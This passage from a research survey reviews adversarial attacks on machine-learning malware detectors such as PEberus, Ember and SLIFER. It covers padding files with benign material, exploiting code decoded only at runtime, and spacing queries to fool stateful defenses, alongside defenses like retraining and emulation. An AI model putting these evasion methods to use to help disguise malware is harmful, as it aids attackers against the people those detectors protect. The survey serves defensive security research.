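These attackers tried to beat one detector and hoped the same files would get past the others. *MultiEvasion*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Sun and colleagues, presented an attack that looks for changes that mislead several byte-reading neural networks at once. With full access to the models, the attack got 99.5% of files past two networks and 18.3% past three. It still got 96.4% past a pair in which one network read the file as an image instead of a sequence.

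The two studies are compatible. Files altered to evade one detector often fail against another when they weren't designed to evade both, but an attacker who targets both from the start may do better. The fall from 99.5% to 18.3% suggests that adding a detector can make the attacker's task much harder, even if it resembles the others. Neither study tested a single attack aimed at several detectors with different kinds of features, which PEberus was built to resist. All ten of its checks missed code that a program decodes only when it runs, and the contest's winners exploited this.

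The 2021 contest allows a rough check. Ceschin and Botacin won it with 196 evasions, using 50 samples against six detectors. A sample that evaded all six counted as six evasions, so at most 32 samples can have done so. A combined detector that raised an alarm whenever any of the six did would therefore have stopped at least 18 of the 50 samples, but it would also have raised the false alarms of all six.

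### How well Ember's features hold up

Four of PEberus's classifiers are boosted trees that use Ember features, and this kind of model still performs well. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranked 30 static detectors by accuracy, performance on newer files, resistance to attack and speed. The Ember trees came first overall and on every measure except speed, where extracting the features slowed them down.

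Ponte and colleagues measured resistance by altering 5,000 malicious programs with up to 500 queries per attack. They scored each detector by its detection rate averaged over attacks of increasing size, so 1 would mean that it caught everything. The Ember trees scored 0.80, MalConv 0.18, and a network that treats programs as images 0.01. Only one other model came close to the Ember trees, with 0.79. It reads just the first 100 KB of a file, so it may not have processed much of the added material.

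Some of the 30 models split a file into pieces, classify each piece and take a majority vote, which is meant to guarantee resistance to small changes. Most of these models did poorly against attacks that added large amounts of benign material, probably because the added pieces also counted in the vote. Splitting the file this way lowered the score of the second-placed model from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.58. PEberus avoids this problem because benign verdicts cannot outvote a malicious one.

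First place among 30 is still only a relative result. The Ember trees were the only feature-based model in the benchmark, and the test set excluded packed files, whose contents are compressed or encrypted until the program runs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that 98.35% of altered files evaded the 2018 Ember model.

The Ember model had detected only 18,750 of the 44,607 original files, or about 42%, and altered versions of 18,441 of those got past it. Košťál and Jureček ran six attack configurations on the files and generally kept whichever result had the lowest Ember score. Unlike the contest, they did not check that the altered files still worked, so some of the evasions may be useless to an attacker.

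Newer training data helped. A detector trained on EMBER2024 caught 97.6% of the same original files, and attacks aimed at it succeeded relatively rarely. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study also resisted evasion well, but several others on VirusTotal did not. Files tuned to evade Ember transferred poorly to commercial products, as Salman and colleagues also found.

### Retraining on evasive files

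A defender can label collected evasive files as malware and retrain the model. Ceschin and colleagues tried this with needforspeed in 2020. The share of evasive files it missed fell from 100% to 0%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. The evasive files were probably so similar to ordinary software in the features the model used that it could not flag them without flagging ordinary software too.

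A newer experiment had better results, though on a small scale. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on Ember features for each of three malware families. They attacked each model, retrained it on the successful evasions, and repeated the cycle until the attack found few or no new evasions.

| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
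|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round was not dependable, and for DCRat it barely helped because the attacker found other changes that worked. Each of the first three attacks on DCRat produced 155 new evasive files before the supply ran out. Ordinary accuracy did not fall, and it improved for two of the three families.

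But each experiment used only 250 malicious and 250 benign files, split between training and testing. The evasion rates are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files, so the remaining 1.89% for Strab would be a single file. If the number of benign test files was similar, one false alarm would mean a rate of about 2%, so the experiment was too small to show whether a model met a 1% limit. The final test also used the same attack method as the retraining, so it shows that the models had learned to resist that method, but not whether they would resist a different one, such as hiding the malware inside another program.

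### Watching programs run

Quiring's team proposed adding dynamic analysis to PEberus. In principle, this addresses the weakness that the winning attackers exploited.

Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) built *SLIFER*, a detector that combines static and dynamic analysis. A file first goes through about 2,700 signature rules, then MalConv, then the standard Ember model. If none of them raises an alarm, an emulator runs the file and a neural network examines the record of what the file did. As in PEberus, one alarm is enough to classify the file as malware.

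To test it, they added benign material to malware until it evaded the Ember model, then submitted the altered files to the whole system. They repeated the test once without dynamic analysis and once without the signatures. The table gives the share of altered files that each version detected.

| Attack and thresholds | Whole system | Without dynamic analysis | Without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
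| Added sections, original thresholds | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Added sections, tuned thresholds | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| Appended data, original thresholds | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Appended data, tuned thresholds | 89% | 80% | 81% |

Ponte and colleagues credit the signatures for SLIFER's robustness and call the effect of dynamic analysis marginal. Removing the signatures did usually reduce robustness more, but removing dynamic analysis still lowered it by 7 to 10 percentage points, and in the last row it had a slightly larger effect than removing the signatures. Part of the signatures' contribution was luck. Some of the added benign material happened to contain patterns that triggered a rule, so the rules caught 20 files after the attack that they had missed before it. In other cases the additions pushed a file past a rule's size limit, so the rule no longer applied.

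The added sections barely affected the dynamic component, which by itself detected 47% of the original malware and 45% of the altered versions. It missed the rest largely because the emulator often failed to run a file. Classifying every file the emulator couldn't run as malware would have raised SLIFER's detection of the altered files from 86% to 93%, but it would also have raised the false positive rate on the source dataset from 6.4% to 26%.

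Dynamic analysis was also slow. Benign programs have to pass every stage, and SLIFER took an average of 6.3 seconds to clear one with emulation and 0.34 seconds without it. With emulation, it would have exceeded the contest's five-second limit on a typical benign file.

The 2026 study *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* tests how much such a system depends on secrecy. Its detector also has three stages: 236 signature rules, boosted trees with Ember features, and emulation. The study compares four attackers: one who knew none of the components and practiced on a public Ember model, one who knew the signatures, one who had a copy of the tree model, and one who had both.

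In the standard configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by attackers who did not know them, but only about 25% by attackers who did, because those attackers could avoid adding anything that would trigger a signature. Much of the protection that signatures gave in SLIFER may therefore have depended on the attacker not having read them. Many of the signatures in both systems came from public collections.

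How the stages were connected also mattered. In the standard configuration, only the last stage could clear a file. Faster versions let the tree model clear any file it scored as very likely benign, so malware that got past the signatures and the trees never reached the emulator. These versions were less robust overall. The fastest one to train also used far fewer emulation records, and its dynamic stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

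Neither experiment settles whether dynamic analysis would have protected PEberus from evasion. Both used emulation, which takes less computation than a full sandbox but records less and fails more often. Both also tested attacks that add material to a file. The compound study deliberately excluded packing and other ways of disguising the program itself, although dynamic analysis should help most against these methods. It also did not test attacks on the dynamic stage, such as malware that hides its malicious behavior while being observed, so its results are probably optimistic in that respect.

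### Remembering queries

Attackers may also adapt to stateful defenses, such as PEberus's record of flagged files. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that attackers can use a defense's reactions to learn how far apart to space their queries. This raised the success rate of existing attacks on several such defenses from almost 0% to almost 100%.

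A defender could respond by treating less similar queries as related, but this would cause more false positives. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived mathematical limits on how many attacks a stateful defense can detect at a given false positive rate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Both papers deal mainly with images, so their results may not apply directly to programs.

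Quiring's team predicted that better detectors would push attackers toward systematic querying, and recent laboratory experiments support this. Against the ordinary models of Jurečková and colleagues, the automated attack needed an average of 16 to 31 queries for a successful evasion, about as many as the winners of the 2020 contest used per sample. After one round of retraining, the averages ranged from 60 to 932. After repeated rounds, only one family still yielded an evasion, and it required 3,118 queries.

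A stateful defense therefore has more queries to detect when the model is harder to evade, and a search that takes thousands of queries is easier to notice than one that takes 16. Jurečková and colleagues did not combine the two defenses, so how much the combination would help is unknown. It would not help against an attacker who practices on a copy of the detector.

Slow detectors also discourage queries, though perhaps not enough to stop an attacker. The compound study did not attack its complete system directly because emulation took about eight seconds per file, which made thousands of searches impractical. At that speed, 500 queries take a little over an hour. That delay is a serious obstacle for researchers testing hundreds of samples on 37 versions of a detector, but hardly for a criminal hiding one program.

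### Testing against attackers who know the defense

Many of the encouraging results for combined defenses come from attackers who ignored part of the combination. Salman and colleagues attacked one of three detectors at a time, and the SLIFER attack targeted only the Ember model. An adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted for the defense it faces, can give a very different result.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for each of 13 published defenses, mostly for image recognition. All 13 were much weaker than their developers had reported, including some that combined several models. Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr and colleagues found that these had often missed the defense's weakest point, and that simple attacks aimed there worked better than elaborate general ones.

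Quiring, Arp and Rieck, three of the people behind PEberus, addressed the same problem with other researchers in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022). The paper describes ten common mistakes and reports at least three of them in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. One is lab-only evaluation, in which researchers test a system only in the laboratory, without discussing what would change in practice. Another is an unsuitable threat model, meaning wrong or missing assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. The paper recommends that researchers in most cases assume an attacker who adapts to the system and looks for its weaknesses.

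Independent attackers tested PEberus in the 2020 contest, which avoided some of the usual problems of a laboratory test. But the contest's threat model was weaker than the one *Dos and Don'ts* recommends, because the attackers had only black-box access and finished before *Against All Odds* publicly disclosed which checks a file had to pass.
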